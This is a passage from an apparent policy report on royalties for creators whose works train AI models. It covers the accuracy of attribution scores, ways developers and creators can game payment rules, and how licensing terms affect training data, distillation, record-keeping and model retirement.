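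### How accurate the scores are

Researchers can rarely check an attribution score against a known right answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, created such a check by teaching a language model invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain word. Only the documents stating a fact could have taught it to the model, so a good attribution method should rank them first.

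When only one document stated each fact, TRAK found it about 90% of the time, but when 50 documents did, it found fewer than five of them. EK-FAC, a related method, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that copied the format of the test question but covered a different subject reduced TRAK's success almost to zero. Simple word matching did much better, though largely because the invented names were unique. The drop in accuracy when many documents state the same fact is a concern for news publishers, because dozens of outlets often report the same event.

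Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how the methods treat words that the model predicts confidently. The usual gradient for a word shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model has learned a fact well enough to predict it with 99% confidence, the words that state it count for only 1% of their full weight, and unpredictable filler dominates the document's score. Removing this factor and counting only each document's highest-scoring words raised the success rate by 35 to 72 percentage points. Attribution may therefore improve quickly, though it may remain harder for a musical style, which has thousands of sources, than for an invented fact with one clear source.

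A royalty also depends on the size of each score, which is harder to get right than the ranking. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, trained a music generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. They compared the results with the scores from two gradient-based methods. Both methods ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. Dividing a fixed pool in proportion to the scores would cancel out a uniform difference in scale. It would not correct scores that tended to fall as an artist's true contribution rose, which happened for six of the 22 artists under one method and three under the other.

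Zhang and colleagues use this accuracy to design a contract that combines a fixed fee with a royalty. The royalty rate is I/α, up to a maximum of 100% of the revenue attributed to the artist. I measures how reliably the score tracks the true contribution, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect score, and α measures how much the artist dislikes uncertain income. For a fairly cautious artist with an α of 2, the rate would be 50% with a perfect score. With the typical score in the experiment, it would be only about 2.4%, and the rest of the payment would be a fixed fee.

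At most one of the 22 artists, a classical musician with 31 tracks, had a score accurate enough for a royalty to work better than a fixed fee. In a second experiment, with a model that writes melodies and chords, none of 100 artists did. Halving the loss from poor attribution would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times as high. This formula assumes that somebody wants pay to match contribution. Without that goal, a profit-maximising platform in the economic model always chooses a fixed fee, because under a royalty it must also compensate the artist for the risk. When several platforms compete, better attribution benefits a platform only once it becomes the most accurate, so platforms that are behind have little reason to improve theirs.

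Another problem, according to Han and colleagues, is that some recordings score highly for almost every output. They trained four music generators on 30,000 ten-second clips and split each clip's score into a part common to all outputs, a part shared by a group of outputs, and a part specific to one output. The common part made up 11% to 40% of the variation in the simplest gradient scores, 6% to 13% in LoGra's and at most about 4% in TRAK's, compared with the 0.2% expected by chance. If royalties followed the raw scores, the owners of those clips would earn something from nearly every song, whatever the customer asked for.

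These payments may be deserved. When Han and colleagues removed the 10% of clips with the highest common scores and retrained, outputs in general became less likely than when they removed a random 10%. The clips seem to have taught the models something general about music. A contract could pay for that with a flat fee and base royalties on the part specific to each output. Genre labels would be a poor substitute for this calculation, because two outputs in the same group shared a genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

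The choice of method can also change who gets paid. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared methods based on gradients, on a language model's internal states and on surface similarity, and found little agreement among them. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that no method was best at every task and that simpler methods were sometimes competitive.

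In music, a single score also doesn't show whether a track contributed its melody, which would benefit the songwriter, or its sound, which would benefit the label. *ARIA* (2026) examines influence separately for different musical aspects. Its reliability checks ranked four attribution methods in the same order as a test with known answers did. If that holds for large models, a collecting society could compare methods without paying for retraining.

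### How a developer can lower authors' pay

An accurate score is still a poor basis for payment if the developer can change it. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer could reduce what it owes while following all the rules. In the paper's scenario, an independent party holds authentic copies of the books, examines the model that customers use and calculates the payments. The developer can't see the method or use it to get scores, and controls only how it trains the model.

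The researchers trained a small language model on 20 popular public-domain books, including *Moby-Dick* and *Dracula*. They treated 15 as belonging to authors who must be paid and five as free to the developer, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the books. The model continued 200 passages, ten from each book. At five points in each continuation, the attribution method ranked all the training examples, and the payment was split equally among the 1,000 highest-scoring ones. Before any manipulation, the authors received $0.72 of each $1, close to their 75% share of the books.

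Next, the developer trained the model further on the authors' books, which a company might do anyway to improve the model's writing. In some versions, the developer also made the model unlearn the free books by adjusting the weights to predict them less well. As in the example of the ballad and the march, works that the model has learned well tend to have smaller gradients than works it has learned badly. Keating and colleagues therefore expected credit to move from the authors' books to the free ones, and it did.

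| Training after the original run | Authors' share under TRAK | Authors' share under LoGra | Correct predictions on authors' text | Judge picks the right book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| Authors' books, mild unlearning of free books | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Authors' books, strong unlearning of free books | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

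Another language model, GPT-4o, judged each continuation by choosing the book it most resembled from a list of all 20. GPT-4o chose correctly more often after every manipulation, so the manipulated model still wrote in the authors' styles while they earned less. The worst-affected author's share fell from 13 cents to one cent under TRAK with strong unlearning. In a separate demonstration, a model trained on the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet* kept writing about Luke and the Death Star, while the payment to George Lucas fell from $0.45 to $0.10 and Shakespeare received more of the credit.

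Further training on the authors' books alone cost them only seven cents under TRAK and five under LoGra. The fall to $0.26 also required strong unlearning of the free books. This difference affects whether the developer could plausibly deny its motive. Any company can explain why it trained a model further on good novels, but an auditor who saw the training records would probably also ask why it deliberately made the model worse at predicting books it could use for free, which would be harder to explain.

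The manipulation also lowered the model's quality. The model correctly predicted the next character of unseen text from the authors' books 68.1% of the time at first and 48.4% after strong unlearning. The judge's results don't rule out damage, because text can become easier to recognise as *Dracula* while getting worse, for instance by repeating typical phrases. If the pool were $10 million a year, the strongest manipulation would save the developer $4.6 million under TRAK and $1.2 million under LoGra. A commercial developer might lose more than that if customers noticed the decline.

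It is also unclear whether the effect would occur in a large model. The test model had about 11 million weights, hundreds of times fewer than a small modern chatbot, and read text one character at a time. Keating and colleagues plan to test models with 8 to 30 billion weights. The theory may not apply equally to music, where Han and colleagues found that the size of a clip's gradient had little to do with whether it scored highly across all outputs. The experiment does show that independent calculation is not enough to protect authors, because the manipulation happens before the calculation.

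### How creators can raise theirs

Creators also have reasons to manipulate attribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could copy its works, split or merge its collection, or add AI-generated images to it, and leave defences to future research.

Even under the Shapley Royalty Share, a rights holder can earn more by registering copies of its own works. If B, from the earlier example, registers a second copy of its catalogue under another name, the copy adds nothing to the model, but B's combined share rises from 30% to 33%. This is because B's works are now more likely to join before A, when they add the most. Further copies raise B's share towards a limit of 40%. A rule that pays the 1,000 highest-scoring examples equally could reward copying more, since each copy might take its own place among the 1,000.

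Imitating a famous song is harder for an operator to detect. If customers often ask for songs in the style of a 1980s hit, an uploader could record a close imitation and add it to the training data. Under similarity scoring, the imitation would receive credit whenever the hit did. Under leave-one-out, it could also reduce the original artist's pay, because removing the hit would change little while a near-copy remained. Keating and colleagues cite earlier attacks on gradient scores in which a data supplier increased its payments by providing material that the model predicts badly, so a deliberately strange recording might earn more than a good one.

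Zhang and colleagues describe how a creator who reports her own attribution scores could manipulate them without changing her music. If she moves every score halfway towards her average, her expected income stays the same, but its uncertainty costs her three quarters less. They prove that no contract combining a fixed fee with a proportional royalty can deter this. They recommend that the platform or an independent body calculate the scores, but Keating and colleagues show why the platform should not be trusted to do so alone.

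Paying by the number of works encourages creators to submit large numbers of them, much as Michael Smith flooded streaming services with AI-generated songs. Chaimanowong (2026) notes in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* that a fund dividing its money by volume, as Shutterstock's does, may attract large amounts of AI-generated material unless the platform can recognise it.

Chaimanowong looks for a payment rule that doesn't need an AI detector. In his model, each creator can make a work by hand at some cost, generate one with AI for nothing, or leave. Handmade works match the creator's own taste, while the AI produces some kinds of work far more often than others. Without intervention, most creators use AI, so popular categories become overcrowded and niche ones have too few works. A work earns (p/q)^α before the platform takes its cut, where p is the category's share of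 the audience, q is the amount of work in it, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and q is four times p, a work earns half as much as it would if p and q were equal.

The platform can add a bonus that depends on a work's category and how crowded that category is, but not on how the creator made the work. Chaimanowong shows that a suitable bonus encourages more handmade work and raises the platform's own profit. He assumes that creators can't steer the AI towards a niche, which is less realistic now that users can describe what they want in detail. His model also concerns payments for works that people view, so a training pool would need another measure of which kinds of work are scarce.

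### Payment rules that are harder to exploit

A contract can remove the developer's gain from the manipulation that Keating and colleagues tested by reserving a fixed share of revenue for authors, such as 30%, and using attribution only to divide that share. The developer saves money only because moving credit to a free book lowers its bill, and under this contract moving credit would not change what it owes. The developer would still have a motive to favour some authors over others if it owned some of the works, as Yahoo does in the Internet Licensing Collective's pool. Creators could also still manipulate their scores, but at the expense of other creators instead of the developer. Authors' total would also no longer rise if customers came to rely more on their works.

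Keating and colleagues want designers to test each payment rule on the assumption that authors, AI companies and users all pursue their own interests without breaking the rules. They don't claim that every attribution scheme must fail. A collecting society could run such a test before signing a licence. It could give one team a small model and a bonus for lowering the payments without reducing the model's quality, and another team a catalogue and a bonus for raising its share. This would be much cheaper than discovering the weaknesses after payments had begun.

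Another approach is to pay only for influence the system can record. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) propose that a generator may imitate an artist or song only if the owner has agreed, and that the owner earns money when a user's request names that artist or song. The team works at Sony AI, part of a group that also owns a major record label. Software would identify the artists and songs in a request, then look up the owners' conditions in a registry, and would treat anyone not listed as having refused.

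The musician Grimes, for example, allows people to use a synthetic version of her voice in their own original songs. A user who asked for "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice would get a refusal, because her terms don't cover other people's songs and the song is not in the registry. If the user uploaded an original melody instead, the system would generate the track and record that Grimes was due a payment. The system doesn't need to estimate influence, much as ElevenLabs can pay for a voice by counting how often customers select it.

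Kim and colleagues built a music generator that accepts no written requests. A user supplies registered recordings, and the system logs which one it used for each instrument. To check that those recordings shaped the result, the researchers replaced one and generated the part again. The part's timbre became more like the new recording's, with similarity rising from 0.63 to 0.89, while the harmony still followed the accompanying music. They also searched 994 generated parts for copies of training recordings that were not credited in the log, and found one copy. It reappeared in all eight further attempts with the same inputs, so a rare copy may still be repeatable. The search covered only melodic instruments and one catalogue.

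Payments based on such logs go to the artists whom users choose, but not to the owners of the recordings that trained the model. Hutiri and colleagues therefore envisage a separate payment for training, followed by recurring payments for use in requests and a share of revenue when users distribute the results. They acknowledge that famous artists would benefit most, since users rarely ask for musicians they don't know. Many requests name no artist. A customer who types "a slow synth ballad about rain" is asking for a genre, and no single owner can consent to its use or collect its royalties. Hutiri and colleagues suggest that the system could respond by recommending particular artists, which would give whoever controls the recommendations considerable power over who gets paid.

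## Effects on which data developers use and record

Developers choose training data work by work or source by source, and payment affects those choices when adding a work raises the bill. A fee for each work always raises the bill, and payment based on attribution often does, but most pools and levies charge the same rate whatever the collection contains.

### The decision to add one more work

Suppose a chatbot model will earn $10 million over its life, ignoring serving costs, and its developer could add a publisher's cookery archive to the training data. The archive would bring in another $50,000 and cost $5,000 to obtain and prepare. In the table, v is the added revenue, k the cost of obtaining and preparing the work, f a fee, s a percentage of revenue, and t the increase in the developer's total royalties from adding the work.

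| Scheme | Add the work if | Cookery archive | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per work | v > k + f | Yes at a fee of $30,000, no at $60,000 | Each work, its owner and its price |
| Fixed sum for a pool, already paid | v > k | Yes | Proof that the licence covers the work |
| Percentage pool or levy, already owed | (1 − s)v > k | Yes | Revenue, plus the works if they decide how the pool divides it |
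| Attribution | v > k + t | Depends on the credit it receives | A copy of each work, its owner, and the outputs sold |

Under a 10% pool, the developer keeps $45,000 of the extra revenue, or $40,000 after paying to prepare the archive. It has the same reason to add nearly everything else the pool covers, and will leave out only works that cost more to prepare than they earn, such as duplicates and badly scanned pages.

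A developer that uses even one work from a voluntary pool owes the full percentage of its revenue. If it would earn $10 million without any of the members' works, a 10% share would take $1 million of that. The works would together have to raise its revenue by more than 11% to make joining worthwhile, or by about 43% at GEMA's 30% share. A voluntary pool therefore encourages a developer to use either all of the members' works or none of them, while a developer that cannot avoid a levy has no reason to use fewer works.

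The effect of paying by attribution is harder to predict because the credit a work receives can differ from the revenue it adds. Suppose the developer owes 10% of the revenue credited to the archive. If the method credits the archive with the $50,000 it adds, the royalty is $5,000 and the developer includes it. But many people ask chatbots about food, so the method might credit the archive with 6% of all revenue, or $603,000, even though the model could have answered most of those questions nearly as well from free recipes. The royalty would then be about $60,000, more than the archive adds, and the developer would do better to leave it out. If that credit would otherwise have gone to other cookbooks that are also owed royalties, the developer would mostly be paying one owner instead of another, and its total bill would hardly change.

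Paying by attribution discourages developers from using works they must pay for when those works resemble free ones. Wang and colleagues' score partly avoids this because it measures what owners' works add to a model trained on public-domain data. A contract could limit the total royalty in the same way, so that a recipe archive, for example, earned money only to the extent that it improved on free recipes.

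A fee per work also excludes works whose owners would have accepted very little, because clearing the rights can cost more than a developer expects to earn from the work. Peukert cites research finding that nobody can identify or locate the owners of about 13% of in-copyright books in the EU, and that clearing the rights to a work can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising it. If scanning an old book costs $10, clearing it would cost $200 to $500. A developer that expected to earn $100 from the book would leave it out even if the owner wanted only $1.

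### Free text as a substitute

A developer can avoid royalties by training on text that anyone may use. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues tested how well this works in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). They gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, US government documents, old books, computer code and the community recipe site Foodista. They excluded text whose licence forbids commercial use.

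Kandpal and colleagues trained small models of identical design on different collections of text. The model trained on their open collection beat those trained on three earlier open collections on every benchmark. A model trained on FineWeb, a collection of unlicensed web pages, was better still on most benchmarks. The model trained on the new open collection did best on academic knowledge but clearly worse on everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues point to research linking one of the common-sense benchmarks to personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport, which the open collection covers poorly. The text a developer would miss most therefore comes partly from the people least able to negotiate a licence.

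Kandpal and colleagues then trained two models with 7 billion weights each on free text, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion. Both models were competitive with models of the same size and training budget that had learned from unlicensed text, such as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2. But those models date from 2023 and 2024, and Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model from 2025 trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both free-text models on most benchmarks. In a small model, free text can apparently replace text that developers would have to pay for, but it runs short as training budgets grow.

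Openly licensed and public-domain data run short sooner in languages other than English and in media other than text. *The German Commons* (2025) assembles 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, less than half of 1% of what Qwen3 8B used. For images, Peukert compares a public-domain collection of 12.4 million pictures with a scraped one of 5 billion. He also cites evidence that language models answer questions about copyrighted books better when those books were in their training data. Few other texts can teach a model what is in a particular novel, though many can teach it to write.

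The Dutch model GPT-NL gives a less favourable picture of restricted data. Its makers use only material they have explicit permission to use, including news archives whose publishers took a share of revenue and no money upfront. They exclude the open web and Wikipedia, although EU law would allow them to use pages whose owners haven't opted out. On the Wolters Kluwer blog, Keller compares GPT-NL with Apertus, a Swiss model that uses the open web but removes pages whose owners object. A version of Apertus with 8 billion weights, smaller than GPT-NL, scored higher on all four Dutch benchmarks, and GPT-NL did barely better than guessing on factual knowledge.

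Keller, who would prefer a levy, acknowledges that this isn't a controlled comparison, since Apertus also had a larger and different collection and GPT-NL had not finished training. The test by Kandpal and colleagues is better designed, and its results are much less discouraging. GPT-NL's makers also did the opposite of what a royalty would encourage, because they used the works they must pay for and left out the free web.

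### Customers' data and synthetic data

Developers can also use data their customers produce. Peukert notes that some of the most valuable commercial data, such as click records, may fall largely outside copyright. Chatbot conversations show what people ask and whether they accept the answer, and consumer terms often let the developer train on them unless the user objects. Royalties on published works would make this data more attractive, which would favour companies that already have hundreds of millions of users over start-ups.

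Conversations are still a poor replacement for books or recordings. They also contain other people's works. If a subscriber pastes a paywalled article into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the developer may later train on the article, but its records will show only a customer's conversation.

Peukert doubts that synthetic data, meaning text or images that a model generates for training, can solve the problem of supply alone. He reasons that a model can only recombine what it has already learned, and he cites research on "model collapse", in which models that train on the output of other models get worse.

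Synthetic data makes the origin of a collection harder to establish. Kandpal and colleagues excluded it from their dataset because it is unsettled whether a company may openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. Adobe had this difficulty with Firefly, an image generator it promoted as safe for commercial use because it was trained mainly on Adobe's own stock library. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated images that contributors had uploaded to the library, some of them made with a rival tool, Midjourney. Adobe had a licence from each contributor, but those licences didn't identify whose photographs had trained Midjourney.

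### Distillation

A developer can train a new model on its old model's outputs, which keeps much of what the old model learned from works the developer must pay for without using those works again. Suppose a developer earns $20 million a year from a music generator and owes 30% of that, or $6 million, for training data. If training a successor this way cost $2 million and the developer owed nothing for it afterward, the developer would recover the cost in four months, provided customers didn't notice a drop in quality.

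Hutiri and colleagues see synthetic data as a serious weakness of payment for training. Once a model has learned the patterns in a catalogue, its developer can train later models on synthetic data from it, and by the second or third generation nobody can trace the original owners. A record label that charges only for the first model may therefore be selling its catalogue once, even if its contract provides for royalties.

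When a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, known as distillation, copyright law may not help the people whose works trained the original model. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) discusses Anthropic's complaint that rivals learned from Claude through millions of queries, and asks whether that is theft or just learning if copyright doesn't protect AI outputs. A songwriter whose songs trained the original model would be in a weaker position than Anthropic, since her works are one step further from the new model. Developers can protect themselves by forbidding distillation in their terms of service, but this doesn't protect the people whose works trained their models.

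According to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026), technology companies and national security experts want action against Chinese companies that distil American models. But Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, would do nothing and suggests that American companies could distil models too. If his view prevails, distilled models will become more common, and royalties that apply only to the original model will cover a shrinking share of the market.

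### Whether a royalty follows a work into a new model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. A fine-tuned model starts from the old model's weights, so it probably still contains any song the old model had memorised. On the Munich court's reasoning, the songwriter's claim would probably continue. A distilled model starts with new weights and is trained only on the old model's outputs, so it would contain the song only if those outputs included it.

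Attribution doesn't automatically credit the works behind a distilled model, which is trained on an older model's outputs. The method would compare the new model's outputs with its training data, which consists of the old model's outputs and perhaps some other works. It would then have to trace the credit for the old model's outputs back to the works that model was trained on. If the old model's outputs account for 40% of a new song, and a label's recordings account for half of those outputs, the label should receive 20% of the credit. If each estimate could be a quarter too high or too low, the label's share could be anywhere from about 11% to 31%. The developer would also have to keep the old model, its training data and the synthetic songs.

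A contract can avoid this calculation by listing the kinds of model the developer owes the royalty on, including any model that starts from the licensed model's weights or trains on its outputs. Some AI companies already restrict how others train on their outputs. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose makers used two tools that turn scanned pages into text. Under one tool's licence, a model trained "substantially" on its output is a derivative. The Indian company Sarvam AI, which provides the other, forbids training on the tool's output without written permission. Text from the two tools made up 0.27% of one stage of Agaram's training and 0.89% of another.

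A music royalty would need a clearer threshold than "substantially". If a single synthetic song in the training data triggered the royalty, the developer of a general chatbot might owe a label a percentage of all the chatbot's revenue. If the threshold were half the data, a developer could mix in enough free material to stay under it. A rate that rose with the share of synthetic data would avoid both problems, but the label would need the developer's records to check that share.

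Another precedent is the "copyleft" free-software licence, which lets anyone reuse code if they release their modified version on the same terms. *The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this obligation from open-source code to the AI models trained on it. Developers would have to disclose the model's design and its training data, according to DigiconAsia's *Digital ethics researchers propose copyleft licensing for AI models* (2026). The proposal would require disclosure rather than payment, but a royalty could attach to later models in the same way. Both obligations would fail if training turned out to be fair use.

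Some small developers already keep separate models because the law is unclear. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model trained to judge the findings reported in research articles. Of its 2,657 training articles, 1,226 had restrictive licences or none. The developer trained a private version on all of them and released another that was fine-tuned on only the permissively licensed articles from this set. The released version still relied indirectly on the other articles, because the system that selected passages for it used word statistics from the full set.

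A contract also binds only the company that signed it. If a rival uses ordinary customer accounts to train its own model on a licensed music generator's outputs, the label has no royalty agreement with that rival. A levy on sales would cover the rival if the law counted this kind of indirect training. Open Future's levy would apply to models trained on publicly available content, and a company could argue that this excludes a model trained only on another model's outputs.

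### What developers' records look like

Any scheme that charges or pays by the work depends on somebody knowing what is in the training data, but an early audit suggests that the records are often poor. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced 1,858 datasets in 44 collections widely used for fine-tuning, and found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of datasets and often gave the wrong one for the rest. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the audit as evidence that missing or ambiguous records make it harder to comply with licences or reproduce results.

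Many licensing errors arise when people republish other people's data. Kandpal and colleagues use the term "license laundering" for redistributing a work under a licence its owner never gave. They also warn that an open licence on a collection, such as FineWeb's, doesn't cover the documents inside it. To find openly licensed web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of the web for Creative Commons notices. Software couldn't tell whether a notice covered the whole page or only one photograph, so they checked the thousand largest sites by hand.

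*Agaram 2.5B* shows how such errors spread. Its developers let leading models such as Claude and GPT plan the work and write the users' side of training conversations, but not the replies that the Tamil model would learn to imitate. An audit still found two places where text from those models had entered the training data. An earlier training stage had also used two public Tamil datasets that others had produced with leading models. One was labelled for commercial use, but the English dataset it was based on allowed only non-commercial use. Agaram's developers found all this because they looked, and a developer has less reason to look if each discovery adds to its bill.

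Records of web data may be even harder to complete. A Californian bill would require developers to list the copyrighted works they trained on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, argues on Techdirt that the information needed to do this often doesn't exist. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works, and a software company can register code without making it public. He expects such a requirement to strengthen the largest developers. His argument about missing information is convincing for individual web pages but much less so for books and commercial recordings, which have publishers and catalogue numbers.

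Anthropic's two ways of acquiring books show how valuable purchase records can be. Besides downloading pirated copies, it bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. In 2025 Judge Alsup found this lawful because each scan replaced a copy that Anthropic had paid for. If buying and scanning a used book cost $20, the 482,000 titles in the settlement would have cost less than $10 million, compared with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay. But authors receive nothing from second-hand sales, and if training required permission and a royalty, a developer would still owe the royalty on books it had bought.

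### When it pays to keep records

Developers benefit from records that prove their bill should be low or that they bought a work lawfully, but are worse off with records that show what they owe. Which effect is larger depends on how the scheme treats works of unknown origin.

If a royalty scheme charges nothing for undocumented works, developers can save money by keeping no records. Suppose a developer has 2 million works that each earn a royalty of $1 a year. With complete records, it owes $2 million a year. Without records, it owes nothing but may be sued. If losing would cost $50 million, it expects to save money by keeping no records whenever it thinks the chance of losing in a given year is below 4%. Developers that keep careful records would also have higher costs than competitors that don't.

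A default charge for undocumented works gives developers a reason to keep records. If the charge is $1 a work, a developer that has used 10 million works without records owes $10 million. If complete records would reduce its bill to $2 million, it should be willing to spend up to $8 million, or 80 cents a work, on them. It would also have a reason to buy data from suppliers with reliable documentation, which would encourage suppliers to improve their records.

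The default charge for undocumented works has to be higher than the average charge for documented ones. If a developer used 10 million works with an average charge of 20 cents, a default of 20 cents per work would cost it $2 million, the same as it would pay with full records. A developer with mostly free works would document them to pay less, while one with mostly payable works would leave them undocumented to avoid paying more. A regulator could then raise the default to match the works that remained undocumented, and repeat this as more developers produced records. This would work only if honest developers could afford to keep records.

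The European Parliament has proposed a presumption of infringement. A text from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments, takes a similar approach. It would have national laws presume that a commercial AI system had trained on protected material if its provider didn't meet transparency requirements. It also calls for payment based on an independent valuation where access to the data isn't possible. A presumption of use wouldn't set a price by itself, so the valuation matters at least as much.

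A default charge could be unfair to a small developer that used a public dataset in good faith. Recording sources instead of individual works would reduce the burden. A developer can record that it took 40,000 pages from a particular site on a particular date without knowing who wrote each page. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security*, the British proposal for a levy on major training runs and heavy use, requires only aggregated records that an auditor can check, not perfect attribution. Such records could be used to divide money among websites and publishers, but not among the individual writers on a forum.

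A default charge also increases the incentive to mislabel data, because calling a payable work "public domain" would remove its royalty. The scheme would therefore need evidence for each label. Kandpal and colleagues offer a reasonable model, as they accepted a source only when they were confident that the licensing information came from the copyright holder. Cryptographic proofs might eventually help. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes a way for a developer to prove which approved data it used in fine-tuning without revealing the data. But such a proof would not show that the data's licences were recorded correctly.

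Under a levy with a single rate, a developer owes the same amount whatever its records contain, so it has little reason to hide them but also little reason to pay for good ones. If the levy fund divides its money according to the works in each training collection, the law must require developers to keep these records and provide funding for some of the work.

Neither a levy nor better records can change what developers put into existing models. *The Remuneration Of Music Creators for the Use of Their Works* (Gervais, 2024) considers how to keep paying musicians once developers have trained on most existing music, and proposes a new legal right for that purpose. For new models, a default charge would have to cover synthetic data too. Otherwise a developer could replace every song it would have to pay for with an imitation from its old model, and truthfully record the whole collection as its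 own work.

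## Effects on how long models stay in service

A developer that retires a model stops running it for customers but can keep the weights. Storing them costs far less than running the model, which ties up expensive chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which costs about $50 a month in ordinary cloud storage. A usage-linked royalty makes running the model more expensive but doesn't affect the cost of storing it, because a stored model produces no outputs and earns no revenue.

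### Comparing an old model with its replacement

Suppose a developer has an old chatbot model that earns $1.00 per thousand queries and costs $0.60 to serve. A replacement would also earn $1.00 but cost $0.80 to serve. The table shows what the developer keeps per thousand queries.

| Royalty | Old model | Replacement | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.40 | $0.20 | Keep the old model |
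| 30% on the old model only | $0.10 | $0.20 | Switch |
| 30% on both | $0.10 | −$0.10 | Keep the old model |

The developer might owe a royalty on only the old model if it trained that model on a licensed catalogue and the replacement on free text. In this example, switching is profitable only if the old model's royalty rate exceeds the replacement's by more than 20 percentage points. A royalty therefore shortens a model's life mainly when the replacement carries no royalty. An annual fee that the developer owes whichever model it runs does not affect how long it keeps the old one.

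Equal royalty rates can still change the decision if the two models earn different amounts. If the replacement is good enough to earn $1.25, the developer keeps $0.45 from it without royalties, compared with $0.40 from the old model, and upgrades. With a 30% royalty on both, it keeps less than $0.08 from the replacement and $0.10 from the old model, so it stays with the old one. The royalty is charged on revenue without deducting computing costs, which favours the model that is cheaper to run. If that is the replacement, the same royalty can speed up the old model's retirement. A small model that earned $0.80 and cost $0.45 to run would be less profitable than the old one without royalties, at $0.35 against $0.40, but slightly more profitable with them, at $0.11 against $0.10.

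These comparisons assume that every customer accepts the replacement. With a royalty on the old model only, the replacement earns twice as much per query, so retiring the old model raises profit only if more than half of the queries move to the replacement. The developer must also recover the cost of training. If switching saves 10 cents per thousand queries and training costs $5 million, that takes 50 billion queries.

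Royalties are most likely to make a model unprofitable when it has few users, because a developer has to reserve some chips for each model however little people use it. Suppose those chips cost $20,000 a month for an old model that brings in $25,000. The developer makes $5,000 a month without a royalty, but loses $2,500 if the royalty is 30% of revenue.

### Fees per training run

A fee per training run has the opposite effect, because the developer pays it only when it trains a new model. If rightsholders charged a total of $2 million per run, the developer in the example would need 70 billion queries to recover its costs, instead of 50 billion. It would probably train new models less often and keep each one in service longer.

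The developer could also avoid the fee by continuing to train its existing model on new material, so the contract has to define what counts as a training run. Suno released its latest generation as three models: a flagship, a less predictable version and a smaller free one. If such models shared most of their training, the developer would presumably count them as one run, while the label would count three.

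### What happens when a licence expires

Many AI licences, like News Corp's with OpenAI, last for a fixed number of years. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence to an AI company. A model keeps what it learned from a book after the licence expires, so the contract needs a rule for models already trained on it.

The mildest rule forbids only new training after the licence expires. It gives the developer a reason to train one last model shortly before expiry and keep it in service as long as possible, because any replacement would need a new licence or have to be trained without the works.

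A stricter rule requires the developer to stop serving the model if the licence isn't renewed, which gives the rightsholder a strong bargaining position. If retraining without its works would cost $5 million, the rightsholder can ask for nearly that much even if the works add little to the model. Each additional licence weakens the developer's position. If it signed one three-year licence a month for three years and then trained a model on all the works, it would face a renewal almost every month. The rule is therefore realistic only for a few large licensors, or for a collective licence with a single expiry date.

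The strictest rule requires the developer to delete the weights. Precedents for compulsory deletion come from legal settlements rather than licences. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built with its users' pictures, after accusing the company of misleading them. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books required the company to destroy the pirated files, but not the Claude models.

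Contracts with ordinary users often have no expiry date. Suno's terms of service give the company a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to use whatever its customers submit, and the songs they generate, for purposes that include improving its models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). ElevenLabs lets people who share their voices in its library withdraw them, though they may agree to a notice period during which existing customers can keep using the voice. A music licence could similarly allow a year to wind down a model, so that neither the label nor the developer could threaten to cut off customers overnight.

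### Released weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer retire the model or count its outputs, because anyone with a copy can keep running it on their own computer. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires users to delete their copies if Meta ends the agreement because they broke its terms, but Meta can't check their computers. In August 2024 Runway removed version 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion from the main site where people downloaded it, but other people's copies stayed online.

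Some model licences charge only large companies. Stability AI, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, lets businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue use many of its models for free and requires larger ones to buy a licence. This can work for companies that are conspicuous enough to sue, but whether a company must pay depends on its revenue, not on how much it uses the model.

Rightsholders who want a royalty or an expiry date will probably forbid developers from releasing model weights. Otherwise, a developer could publish the weights of an ageing model and stop serving it. Customers could then run the model themselves, and the rightsholder would receive nothing.

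### How Suno came to retire its old models

Suno has retired a whole generation of models because the settlement of a lawsuit over training data forced it to, not because of a royalty rate.

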